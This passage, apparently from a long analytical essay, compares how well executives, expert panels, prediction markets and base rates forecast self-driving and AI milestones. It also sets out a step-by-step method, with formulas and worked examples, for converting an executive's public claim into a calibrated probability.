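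The panel's date for AGI is harder to assess. The experts' median is usually given as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047, but both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. If it does arrive by then, the experts gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 40% and 60%, so the experts' overall chance reaches 50% in roughly 2057. These forecasts are also for when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it arrives. Altman's date is January 2029, and we don't yet know whether his date or the panel's is closer.

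### Prediction markets and Tesla

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that might pay one dollar if an event happens. A price of 15 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 15%. Traders lose money when they are wrong, so the price should in theory be better evidence than what an executive says in an interview. Platforms such as Polymarket and Manifold have hosted markets on Tesla's self-driving promises, but nobody seems to have systematically compared the market prices with Musk's statements.

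Predicting more accurately than Musk would not show much skill. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 gave even odds to his annual claim that owners' cars would drive themselves within two years, then applied Laplace's rule as each deadline passed. The probability would stay at 1/2 for three years, then fall to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, reaching 1/9 in 2024. The average squared error over the ten claims would be about 0.10, compared with 0.81 for someone who gave every claim a 90% probability. A market would need an average squared error below 0.10 to show that its traders knew anything beyond Musk's record.

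When a contract pays out also depends on its wording. For Tesla's Austin service, a contract on cars with "nobody in the driver's seat" would have paid out in June 2025, but one on cars with no employee aboard would not have paid out until January 2026.

Markets are also poor at pricing unlikely events that are years away. A trader who is sure that a car will not drive itself within two years can bet against it at 95 cents and collect a dollar at the end, a return of 5.3%. A savings account paying 4% a year would return 8.2% over the same period. Unless the platform pays interest, a price of five cents on the event happening may therefore mean only that nobody finds the price worth correcting.

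### Who beat whom

Nobody has put the same questions to executives, trend-followers and panels on the same day, so any comparison has to be indirect.

| Kind of question | Best so far | Worse, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of existing energy technologies | Wright's and Moore's laws | Expert panels, too pessimistic |
| AI test scores a year ahead | The AI Digest median | The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, too low on programming |
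| Length of software tasks in early 2026 | The trend since 2024 | The trend since 2019 and the expert panel, both too low |
| AI in advanced mathematics | Eric Schmidt's one-year forecast | The 2022 tournament and OpenAI, both too cautious |
| Self-driving in customers' cars | A base rate from past promises | Musk, far too early |

Schmidt's place in the table is based on one forecast, and anyone who picks the best of many executives' predictions after the event will find a good one. The trend since 2024 has a similar weakness, because a forecaster in January 2026 had to choose among three doubling times without knowing which would fit.

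Independent forecasters beat executives most clearly on self-driving cars, which had to cope with every road and already had a long record of missed dates. They did badly at predicting AI's mathematical and programming abilities, which improved faster than in the past. Panel members had little reason to flatter the industry, but many seem to have treated scepticism as the safe choice. Anyone who trusted the superforecasters over the AI companies in 2022 would have been almost certain that no machine would win Olympiad gold within three years.

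## Do commitments that cost something predict better than words?

Independent forecasters sometimes did worse than the executives they distrusted, so it would help to know which executives mean what they say. One clue is how much a speaker would lose by being wrong. The economist Michael Spence set out this principle in a 1973 model of hiring. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to earn a degree. If the extra wages from a degree exceed its cost for able people but not for everyone else, only able people will get one. Employers can then treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if the courses teach nothing useful. This works only because a degree costs more for people who lack the ability.

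Suppose the maker of the laundry-folding robot can earn $5 million by signing a contract with a hotel chain, but must pay $20 million if the robot isn't working by the end of 2028. If the chief executive privately gives the robot a probability p of being ready, signing is worth:

expected gain = 5 − 20 × (1 − p) million dollars

Signing has a positive expected value only if the chance of success is above 75%. A chief executive who puts that chance at 10% would expect to lose $13 million, and one who puts it at 90% would expect to gain $3 million, so signing is good evidence of confidence. But if the contract were worth $18 million and the penalty stayed the same, anyone who put the chance above 10% would sign, and signing would be very weak evidence of confidence.

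Now suppose the chief executive sincerely believes the chance is 90%, but it is really 30%. The company will lose $9 million on average, yet he or she will sign just as readily. The penalty deters only executives who doubt the date themselves. This is a serious limit, because sincere executives can be far too confident, as the surveys of finance executives showed. A penalty may prompt an executive to consult the engineers first, but that doesn't help if nobody knows the answer. Outsiders can detect an honest mistake only when the commitment also tests the claim and they can see the result.

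No systematic study seems to have compared different signals on the same set of predictions. The table lists them roughly from most to least informative, but the order is based on individual cases and reasoning about incentives.

| Signal | What a liar would lose | What a sincere but mistaken speaker would lose | Error it screens out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration that outsiders can repeat | Credibility, as soon as others try it | The same | Both, but only about present ability |
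| Driverless service on a large scale | Permits, and money after crashes | The same | Both, but slowly |
| Statement of fact in a share-sale filing | Damages, and possibly a criminal case | Damages | Lies and careless errors about the present |
| Admission against interest | Investment and staff | The same | Hype, but not needless pessimism |
| Contract with a penalty | The penalty | The penalty | Insincerity |
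| Precise figure in a technical report | Trust among staff and evaluators | Some of that trust | False figures, but not selective ones |
| Statement to a regulator | Permits and fines | Usually little | Lies, if the penalties are large enough |
| Capital spending | The money | The money | Insincerity |
| Accepting liability for crashes | Damages, if enough people use the product | The same | Insincerity |
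| Expectation in a share-sale filing | Damages, if investors can prove disbelief | Usually nothing | Some insincerity |
| Staged demonstration | Little, unless an insider talks | Little | Neither |

### Taking out the driver

In mid-October 2017 Waymo began running minivans on public roads in Arizona with nobody behind the wheel, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Waymo First to Put Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Roads*. Waymo planned to invite members of the public "soon". The company was right about the capability, but it took three years to open the driverless service to everyone in Phoenix, in October 2020 (Waymo, 2020). Earlier that year, only 5% to 10% of its rides were fully driverless, and those passengers had signed confidentiality agreements.

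Cruise also removed the drivers from its cars. *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024) lists four cities where the company ran robotaxis at its height. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in a crash. Cruise then lost its Californian permits, and a year later the business ended. Its managers presumably believed their cars were ready, since they had so much to lose if they weren't.

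A small driverless trial mainly shows what the company believes. In Waymo's safety comparison, human drivers have about one crash causing serious injury every 4.7 million miles. Software ten times as dangerous would average one every 470,000 miles, so a 20,000-mile trial would have only about a 4% chance of including any. Waymo had covered more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, enough to make a defect that bad impossible to miss.

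Outsiders can do this calculation only if they know the mileage. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a human driver would probably have reported to the police, but it could not work out a crash rate because only Waymo disclosed its driverless miles. Waymo did so voluntarily. A company with a bad record would have good reason to keep its mileage secret, so the disclosure itself was some evidence that Waymo's record was good.

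### Accepting the blame

In March 2022 Mercedes-Benz said it would accept liability for crashes caused by malfunctions of Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, as WardsAuto's *Mercedes-Benz Takes Legal Responsibility for Its Level 3 Technology* reports. Mercedes was staking money on the claim that drivers could look away from the road, and Tesla has never done that for its customers' cars. But according to Advertiser.ie's *Mercedes-Benz on automated driving liability crashes*, the promise did not apply if the driver had "failed to comply with their duty of care".

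Mercedes was risking very little in the United States. Drive Pilot worked there only below 40 miles an hour, in daytime traffic jams on approved motorways in California and Nevada. The California DMV also ruled out construction zones, heavy rain and heavy fog. *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S* (Jones, 2024) reports, from a records request, that 65 equipped cars had gone on sale in California by April 2024 and one had sold. Before the system arrived, two lawyers, Nelson and Niehaus (2022), had called the commitment's effect on American consumers and insurers "practically illusory".

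Mercedes paused Drive Pilot in January 2026 and left it out of the updated S-Class. In *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, Dnistran quotes a spokesman as saying that the system offered customers little benefit and that a better one would follow in two or three years. The company also blamed the difficulty of getting approval state by state, according to WardsAuto, and is now working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles an hour. Neither explanation suggests that the original claim was false. The pledge was good evidence that the car could handle a slow traffic jam, but anyone who took it to mean that hands-off, eyes-off driving would soon spread was badly wrong.

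A robotaxi company takes on more liability because there is no driver to blame. Waymo is now arranging insurance and claims handling with Allianz Partners for its planned launches in London and Munich. The premium would be a useful independent forecast, since an insurer that sets it too low loses money. Neither company appears to have published it.

### Contracts and capital spending

Musk's best-known contract with a penalty turned out much better than his predicted dates for self-driving cars. In March 2017 he offered to install a 100-megawatt battery in South Australia within 100 days of signing, or charge nothing. He put the cost of failure at $50 million or more. Tesla had the battery working about two months into the 100 days. That same year, he missed his deadline for a car to drive itself across the United States. But the battery was a much easier promise, because Tesla already sold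 the technology and had installed about half the units before the 100 days began.

In 2015 Westinghouse, a builder of nuclear reactors, took on most of the risk of further cost overruns at two projects in Georgia and South Carolina. It went bankrupt in March 2017, and its parent company, Toshiba, had to pay nearly $6 billion under its guarantees. The owners abandoned the South Carolina reactors, and the first of the Georgia reactors entered service in 2023, seven years late. Westinghouse almost certainly didn't expect this when it agreed to the terms, so its forecast was badly wrong even though it faced a real penalty. The penalty in Helion's contract with Microsoft is hard to weigh while its size remains secret.

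Capital spending has the same weakness. Wessling reports that GM put more than $10 billion into Cruise after buying it in 2016. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* instead cites securities filings for a GM investment of $2.4 billion and operating losses of more than $10 billion, against revenue of under $500 million. The difference may partly be money from Cruise's other investors. Even $2.4 billion is far more than anyone would spend to support a claim they thought false. GM was still investing in Cruise six months before it stopped funding the business.

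AI companies are now making much larger commitments. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic clearly expects demand to keep growing, and it has some reason to, since its quarterly revenue had risen twelvefold in a year.

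Anthropic may even have underestimated its computing needs recently. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than capacity reserved years ahead. If it had foreseen its needs, it would probably have reserved more capacity in advance.

The $895 billion should not be treated as a forecast of any particular capability. A data centre can earn money by running existing kinds of model for more customers, so a company might build one without expecting AGI by any particular date. Anthropic also can't lose more than it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's money on hand at $131 billion, less than a sixth of the commitments. If Anthropic's expectations proved badly wrong, much of the loss could fall on its suppliers and lenders.

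### What companies tell regulators and shareholders

Tesla's letters to California's regulator described its software far more accurately than Musk did in public. But Cruise admitted giving the federal road-safety agency a false record about the dragging crash and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The fine was small, and although the suspension of its permits cost Cruise much more, a manager trying to save the business might have thought the lie worth the risk.

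A filing for an initial public offering carries heavier penalties, partly because the safe harbour for forecasts doesn't cover it. Investors who buy in the offering can sue the company over a false statement of an important fact without proving that anyone lied. Their damages can't exceed the offering price of their shares. Anthropic proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the theoretical maximum for damages is about $58 billion to $64 billion.

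Statements about the future carry less legal risk than statements of fact. In a 2015 case involving Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong, though it can still mislead investors by omitting important facts about its basis. Readers of a filing should therefore separate what a company says it has observed from what it says it expects.

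Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of what Anthropic told investors about AI speeding up its research.

| Filed in 2026 | Recognising an acceleration | The threshold for doubled progress |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | The company might not notice one until afterwards | No current model designated as exceeding it |
| 2 November | It had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards | It might "imminently meet" it |
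| 10 November | The same admission | It had met it, on the basis of expected progress |

Anthropic's policy lets it declare the threshold met if it can "observe or expect" the doubling. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic based the November declaration on expectation. A day earlier, in a technical report on its new model Mythos 5.2, the company had said it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the report was about a single model, while the declaration was about the overall pace of research.

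The declaration is some evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. It commits them to more monitoring and security work under their own policy, and making it would be a legal risk if they knew the company's research was not speeding up. But the declaration may also appeal to investors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as presenting self-improving AI as the core of the business plan while playing down the danger. Companies also have a legal reason to include too many warnings in a filing, because investors sue over the ones they leave out.

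The declaration is nearly impossible to check as a forecast, because Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much they would speed up its research, or when. Its admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration is better evidence, because it concerns the past and reflects badly on the company's monitoring.

### Precise figures and repeatable demonstrations

Redwood Research distrusted Amodei's offhand figure for AI-written code but believed specific, non-speculative claims in Anthropic's system cards, because "there are more mechanisms that prevent falsehoods" in those documents. More people see a system card before it is published, and some of them know the true number. Waymo's published safety figures were also precise, and they held up. IIHS checked the crash reports independently and found almost the same reduction in injury crashes.

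A technically accurate claim can still mislead. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said only that the speed-up was less than twofold. By METR's calculation, the private version implied 1.97, so the public wording hid how close the speed-up was to the threshold. The public conclusion may well have been right, since most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed in July.

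A demonstration can mislead even if it contains no false figures. In October 2016, the month Musk promised the coast-to-coast drive, Tesla released a video of a car driving through Californian streets and parking. An opening caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, who ran Tesla's Autopilot software, testified in a lawsuit that Tesla had mapped the route in advance and that drivers had taken control during practice runs. One car hit a fence while trying to park itself. He said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers already had.

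The number of attempts behind a video matters as much as what it shows. If a car can finish a route unaided only 10% of the time, a crew that films twenty attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one unaided run (1 − 0.9²⁰). A member of the public who took twenty rides would see about 18 failures. Waymo's passengers choose their own journeys and can film them, so weaknesses are much harder to hide. The AI proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 are even easier to check, because anyone can run them through proof-checking software.

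Even a repeatable demonstration shows only how a system performs under the test conditions. Drive Pilot impressed Dnistran's colleagues when they rode in it in 2023, and it presumably would have impressed them again the next day on the same motorway. But they could not learn from the ride whether Mercedes would extend the system to faster roads, or even keep selling it.

### Admissions against interest

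Executives who say something unflattering about their own company's technology usually give up some investment or attention by doing so. In 2025, Tesla's Elluswamy told an Indian podcast that Waymo was "already performing" and that Tesla was "lagging by maybe a couple of years". He was right that Tesla was behind, which Musk rarely conceded. But he probably understated the gap, since Tesla began driverless rides more than five years after Waymo opened them to the public.

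The press can also exaggerate an admission. Wilkins (2025), in *Tesla Executive Admits That Self-Driving Is Going Nowhere Fast*, took Elluswamy's remark to mean that full self-driving was still a couple of years away, but he was comparing Tesla with Waymo, whose cars were already driving themselves.

Lowered targets are also only partly reliable. An executive who abandons a date is nearly always right that the company will miss it, but the replacement date can be just as optimistic. Musk conceded in 2018 that the coast-to-coast drive had not happened, but his new estimate of three to six months was also wrong.

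Giving up altogether is a stronger admission, and GM's was especially hard to make. *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024) reports that for more than a year after Cruise paused its service, GM's executives kept saying the robotaxis would return. GM's decision to stop funding them was better evidence of its plans than any of those statements, but it was poor evidence about the technology, because Waymo more than tripled its rides the following year. In its announcement, GM (2024) cited the time and money that expansion would take. It also blamed an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market", which should have suggested to readers that another company's robotaxis were working.

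## How should a forecaster turn an executive's statement into a probability?

An investor deciding whether to back a company, or a city deciding whether to plan for driverless taxis, needs a probability. Suppose that in December 2026 the chief executive of the laundry-folding company tells a trade fair, "By the end of 2028 our robot will fold laundry as well as any adult, and by 2030 it may be in a million homes." A forecaster can get a probability from this statement in seven steps.

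### 1. Rewrite the claim

The chief executive has made one claim about capability and another about deployment. For the capability claim, the forecaster might ask whether one of the company's robots will pass a test run by an outsider by 31 December 2028. The outsider gives the robot ten baskets of thirty mixed garments each. To pass, the robot must fold at least nine of the baskets as fast as a typical adult, without help from a human operator, and with no more than two garments per basket needing to be refolded. If the company never allows such a test, the answer is no.

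The claim about a million homes uses "may", so no outcome could prove it wrong. An executive could say it while thinking the chance was 5% or 60%. The forecaster can still ask whether the robot will be in a million homes by the end of 2030, but will have to answer mostly from other evidence.

A forecaster also has to interpret date ranges. Redwood Research got its 65% probability for Amodei's code prediction by reading "three to six months" as a median of about 4.5 months, which leaves some chance of a longer wait.

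### 2. Set a prior

The forecaster should next estimate the probability before considering the statement, because people's estimates tend to move towards a date they have just heard. A forecaster who has already heard the claim can ask a colleague who hasn't to make this estimate.

Suppose 30 earlier household robots reached the same stage, folding single shirts in a laboratory, and three of them matched a person on mixed garments within two years. The prior is then 10%. If the company has published its robot's folding speed for several years, the forecaster could extend that trend instead.

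The reference class should consist of projects rather than predictions. A hit rate for predictions, such as the 11% for cultured meat, already reflects the fact that someone made a prediction, so raising it because an executive made one counts the same evidence twice.

### 3. Estimate the likelihood ratio

The forecaster now asks how probable the same words would be if the robot were not going to be ready. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare models that can help. In one, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, the listener thinks there is a probability r that the speaker is perfectly reliable. Otherwise the speaker ignores the truth and makes the claim with probability a, whether or not it is true. This gives:

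likelihood ratio = (r + (1 − r) × a) / ((1 − r) × a)

| Listener's view of the speaker | r | a | Likelihood ratio | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually reliable | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6 | 40% |
| As likely to be reliable as not | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.25 | 20% |
| Habitual optimist | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.12 | 11% |

Suppose the forecaster knows little about the chief executive and chooses the middle row, which gives 20%.

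In this model, a surprising claim should also lower the listener's trust in the speaker. In the top row, the chance that the speaker is reliable falls from 80% to 33%, even though the chance that the robot will work rises to 40%. A second surprising claim from the same person, made before anyone can check the first, should therefore change the listener's estimate less.

The ratio in this model never falls below one. But a company might announce early dates mainly when development is going badly and it needs money, in which case an announcement should lower the forecaster's probability that the date will be met. A rival model by Erik Olsson allows for speakers who are wrong more often than chance. Merdes and colleagues ran simulations of both models and argue that neither solves the problem of establishing a source's reliability from its own testimony. The forecaster also needs to know how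 the speaker's earlier claims turned out.

### 4. Check the speaker's record

A raw hit rate is a poor guide when a speaker has made only a few predictions, because luck has a large effect on it. The forecaster can pull it towards the average for similar speakers:

chance that the next prediction comes true = (1 + hits) / (9 + predictions)

This treats the average as nine earlier predictions, one of which came true. The starting point is then a Beta(1,8) distribution, whose mean of 1/9, or 11%, is about the share of cultured-meat predictions that came true.

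| Speaker's record | Raw hit rate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None in ten | 0% | 5% |
| One in four | 25% | 15% |
| Six in ten | 60% | 37% |

How far a forecaster should pull an executive's record toward the average depends on how much the forecaster thinks executives differ. Beta(1,8) implies that their true hit rates have a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. If they differ more than that, the average should count for less. Halving the prior's weight, to Beta(0.5,4), would raise the estimate after six hits in ten from 37% to 45%. The forecaster should also count a repeated promise only once and leave out predictions that were much easier than the current one.

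Suppose the folding company's chief executive has been right once in four predictions. The record gives 15%, and the likelihood ratio gives 20%. Both figures estimate the chance that the claim is true given that this person has made it, so the forecaster should average them, to get about 17%, rather than use one to adjust the other. A large gap between them would have been a reason to recheck the prior, the ratio and the reference class.

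### 5. Stretch the date

Another method is to multiply the predicted wait by delay factors from similar cases. Suppose the forecaster finds 20 comparable predictions. Three came true on time, and five more came true within twice the predicted time. Of the remaining 12, four came true within four times the predicted time, four didn't, and four are too recent to tell.

Of the eight predictions the forecaster could follow past the second stage, four were still unfulfilled at the third. The estimated share unfulfilled by then is therefore 12/20 × 4/8, or 30%, which leaves 70% fulfilled. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The estimate of the share fulfilled would have been 75% if the forecaster had left out the four recent predictions, and 60% if the forecaster had counted them as failures.

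| Delay factor | Date for the folding robot | Chance that it works by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | End of 2028 | 15% |
| 2 or less | End of 2030 | 40% |
| 4 or less | End of 2034 | 70% |

The first row is close to the 17% from the other method, but the later rows are more useful for planning. A hotel chain might not care whether the robot arrives in 2028 or 2029, but it would want to know that there is a 30% chance it will still be waiting at the end of 2034.

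Delay factors work badly for very short horizons. A product that is due in a week and arrives in three has a delay factor of 3, but that doesn't suggest a ten-year project will take thirty years. The forecaster should therefore use past predictions with similar horizons. If an executive keeps moving a deadline, the forecaster should calculate the delay from the first prediction, because later ones leave out the delay that has already happened.

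### 6. Allow for speakers who share information

Suppose four rival companies also promise a folding robot by the end of 2028, and each promise is evidence about whether this company's robot will work. If the five promises were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2.25, the combined ratio would be 2.25⁵, or about 58, which would raise the 10% prior to 87%. But the companies recruit from the same laboratories, seek money from the same investors and buy grippers from the same supplier, so they may all be making the same mistake.

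Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, often with a remarkably low upper limit. If n speakers are equally accurate and every pair's errors have the same correlation ρ, then:

equivalent number of independent speakers = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.6, five speakers provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones, and even a thousand would provide less than 1.7 would. The formula is for numerical estimates, but as a rough shortcut the forecaster can raise the likelihood ratio to the power of 1.5 instead of 5. The combined ratio is then about 3.3, which raises the 10% prior to 27% instead of 87%. The four rivals together multiply the odds by about 1.5, which raises the forecaster's 17% to 23%.

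The correlation is hard to estimate, but the forecaster can often find out what information the speakers share. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies experts whose opinions depend on each other because they share information. If all five executives became optimistic after watching the same supplier demonstrate a new gripper, the forecaster should count the demonstration once and then ask what else each executive has seen.

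Sarma and colleagues warn that AI laboratories and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. They also note that the companies spending the most on AI are often the ones predicting the fastest progress. A company's spending therefore doesn't independently confirm its forecast.

### 7. Update as time passes

If the robot still doesn't work at the end of 2028, the forecaster should lower the estimate for 2030. The table of delay factors gave a 15% chance of success by 2028 and 40% by 2030, so the chance for 2030 falls to (40 − 15) / (100 − 15), or 29%. The chief executive's record is now one in five, but that lowers the estimate for the next prediction only from 15% to 14%, because the forecaster already expected a miss.

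A forecaster can check a prediction before its deadline if the company has published intermediate targets. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* by comparing its predicted pace of progress with the actual pace. If the robot's folding speed improves only 65% as fast as planned, a two-year project will take about three years (2 / 0.65 ≈ 3.1).

How accurate a forecast looks depends on which of its predictions are checked. *AI 2027* predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff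 moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, Lifland and other forecasters thought AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, so one year's pace can be a poor guide to the next.

It helps to decide in advance what evidence would require revising the forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. For the robot, the evidence could be a public demonstration with a stranger's laundry.

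### A claim that failed: Tesla's million robotaxis

Dennin reported in *Tesla Autonomy Day* that when Musk promised investors in April 2019 a million robotaxis for the following year, he also gave separate dates for three stages: the software would have all its features by the end of 2019, people in the car would no longer need to pay attention by the second quarter of 2020, and some regulators would start to approve this by the end of 2020. Fortune (2019) reported a weaker claim, that more than a million cars would have the technology ready by mid-2020, for Tesla to turn on during the year.

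Musk's test for the second stage was that Tesla would be confident "from our standpoint", which no outsider could check. A forecaster could instead have asked whether, by the end of 2020, Tesla would let anyone travel in one of its cars with nobody supervising, and whether a million of its cars could operate that way by then.

No car sold to the public could yet drive without supervision. If a forecaster counted about ten well-funded self-driving programmes as ten failures, Laplace's rule would give a prior of 1/12, or 8%. Dennin's list of Musk's earlier claims includes five whose dates had passed, and none of the five had clearly come true, so the forecaster should have given the statement a likelihood ratio only slightly above one.

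The cultured meat count didn't exist in 2019, but Mollick had already found that fewer than a quarter of Kickstarter projects in design and technology delivered on time. Treating that rate as two hits in eight and adding Musk's five misses gives 2/13, or 15%, so a reasonable estimate for the first question was about 12%. A million cars also required approval in many places and a much larger fleet, so the probability for the second question might have been a tenth of that, or about 1%.

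The answer to both questions was no. The squared error on the first question is 0.01, compared with 0.81 for someone who took Musk's "for sure" to mean 90%. This was an easy test, though, because anyone who simply distrusted Musk would have done just as well. Transport Topics' *CEO Elon Musk Makes Self-Driving Technology Tesla’s Costly New Calling* called the timeline "hugely ambitious" at the time, and Fortune took a 3.9% fall in Tesla's share price as a sign that investors were sceptical.

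### A claim that came true: the best competitive programmer

In February 2025 Altman said that an internal OpenAI model ranked about 50th in the world at competitive programming, and that the company might reach number one by the end of the year. He didn't say what would count as number one. It could mean outscoring every human entrant at a major international contest, or holding the top rating on Codeforces, a website where programmers compete all year.

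A forecaster could have set the prior from the trend in OpenAI's Codeforces ratings. 42neurons' *OpenAI models' Codeforces elo ratings over time* reported that OpenAI's best announced model, o3, was equivalent to about the 175th best human, and that the company's rating had risen 44%, or about 840 points, in four months. The best human was still about 1,200 points ahead, a gap OpenAI would close in six months at the same pace or nearly a year at half the pace. Two measurements are a very short trend, so a cautious forecaster might have given a 50% chance of winning a major contest and a 33% chance of topping Codeforces.

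Altman's "might" added almost no evidence, but his claim of 50th place was about the present, and OpenAI's next products would soon test it. If that claim deserved a likelihood ratio of 2, the estimates would rise from 50% to 67% and from 33% to 50%.

In September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams, while the best human team solved 11. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 produced correct answers to 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the hardest on the ninth submission. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the system received the problems in the same form as the teams and that OpenAI had not trained any model specifically for the contest.

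Altman's prediction therefore came true if it meant winning a major contest, but probably not if it was about Codeforces. After the ICPC result, The Algorithmic Bridge noted that at least a few dozen people were still better than the top AI models on Codeforces. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system had also finished behind five of the 330 human contestants at that summer's informatics olympiad for school pupils. A forecaster who had chosen the olympiad as the only test would have marked Altman wrong.

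The squared errors are 0.11 for the contest and 0.25 for Codeforces, an average of 0.18. Giving both claims the 11% from cultured meat would have produced an average of 0.40. But anyone reconstructing these estimates now already knows the results, so both tests are much weaker than forecasts recorded at the time.

### Objections to discounting

Few executives have made enough checkable predictions to establish a reliable record. For the chief executive with one hit in four, the 90% range for the true hit rate is 3% to 34%. This uncertainty matters less for a single claim, because the chance that the next prediction comes true is the average over that range, which is 15%. It matters more for AGI, where nobody has a record. Sarma and colleagues point out that good calibration on short, well-defined questions doesn't guarantee it on long, vague ones. A forecaster can score AI leaders on nearer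 milestones, but should keep a wide range of dates for AGI.

People can also reasonably disagree about the reference class. The State of AI Report got 48% of its yearly predictions fully right, more than four times the rate for cultured meat. If the forecaster gives the starting rate the weight of nine earlier predictions, the same record of one hit in four predictions gives an estimate of 15% with the cultured meat rate and 41% with the State of AI Report's rate. No formula can determine which rate is right, but the choice matters less as the record grows. Ten hits in forty would give 22% and 29%. When the record is short, the forecaster can report both estimates. A hotel chain that would wait before ordering robots at either 15% or 41% doesn't need to choose between them.

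A more damaging objection is that a fixed discount would have missed much of AI's progress in 2025 and 2026. A forecaster who doubled executives' timelines would have moved OpenAI's 2028 date for significant AI discoveries to about 2030, but the discoveries came in October 2026. Any set of delay factors for AI should therefore include those below one, which represent predictions that came true early, and the forecaster should rely on measured trends where they exist.

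The forecaster can also allow for the chance that an old record no longer applies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a field has entered a fast period, in which 60% of predictions come true instead of 11%. After three independent correct predictions in a row, the odds of being in the fast period are 1/9 × (0.60 / 0.11)³, or about 18 to 1. The estimate for the next prediction rises to 57%, compared with 33% from the simple record formula. If the three correct predictions all come from one breakthrough, they are not independent and should move the estimate less.

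Finally, if critics attack every wrong prediction, executives may stop making ones that anyone can check. Redwood Research worried that its own criticism of Amodei would have this effect, and promised to praise AI chief executives who make meaningful short-term predictions. It wanted Anthropic to publish more of them, with clear resolution criteria and horizons of 3 to 12 months, on questions such as which software tasks AI will be able to do on its own.

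Executives would risk less if forecasters scored their probabilities instead of counting their misses. If a robot doesn't work by 2028, an executive who gave it a 30% chance has a squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.81 for one who said 90%. Forecasters should give vague claims a likelihood ratio close to one, so that executives can't gain credibility by avoiding a test. They should also trust an executive who promptly admits a miss more than one who redefines the prediction afterwards.
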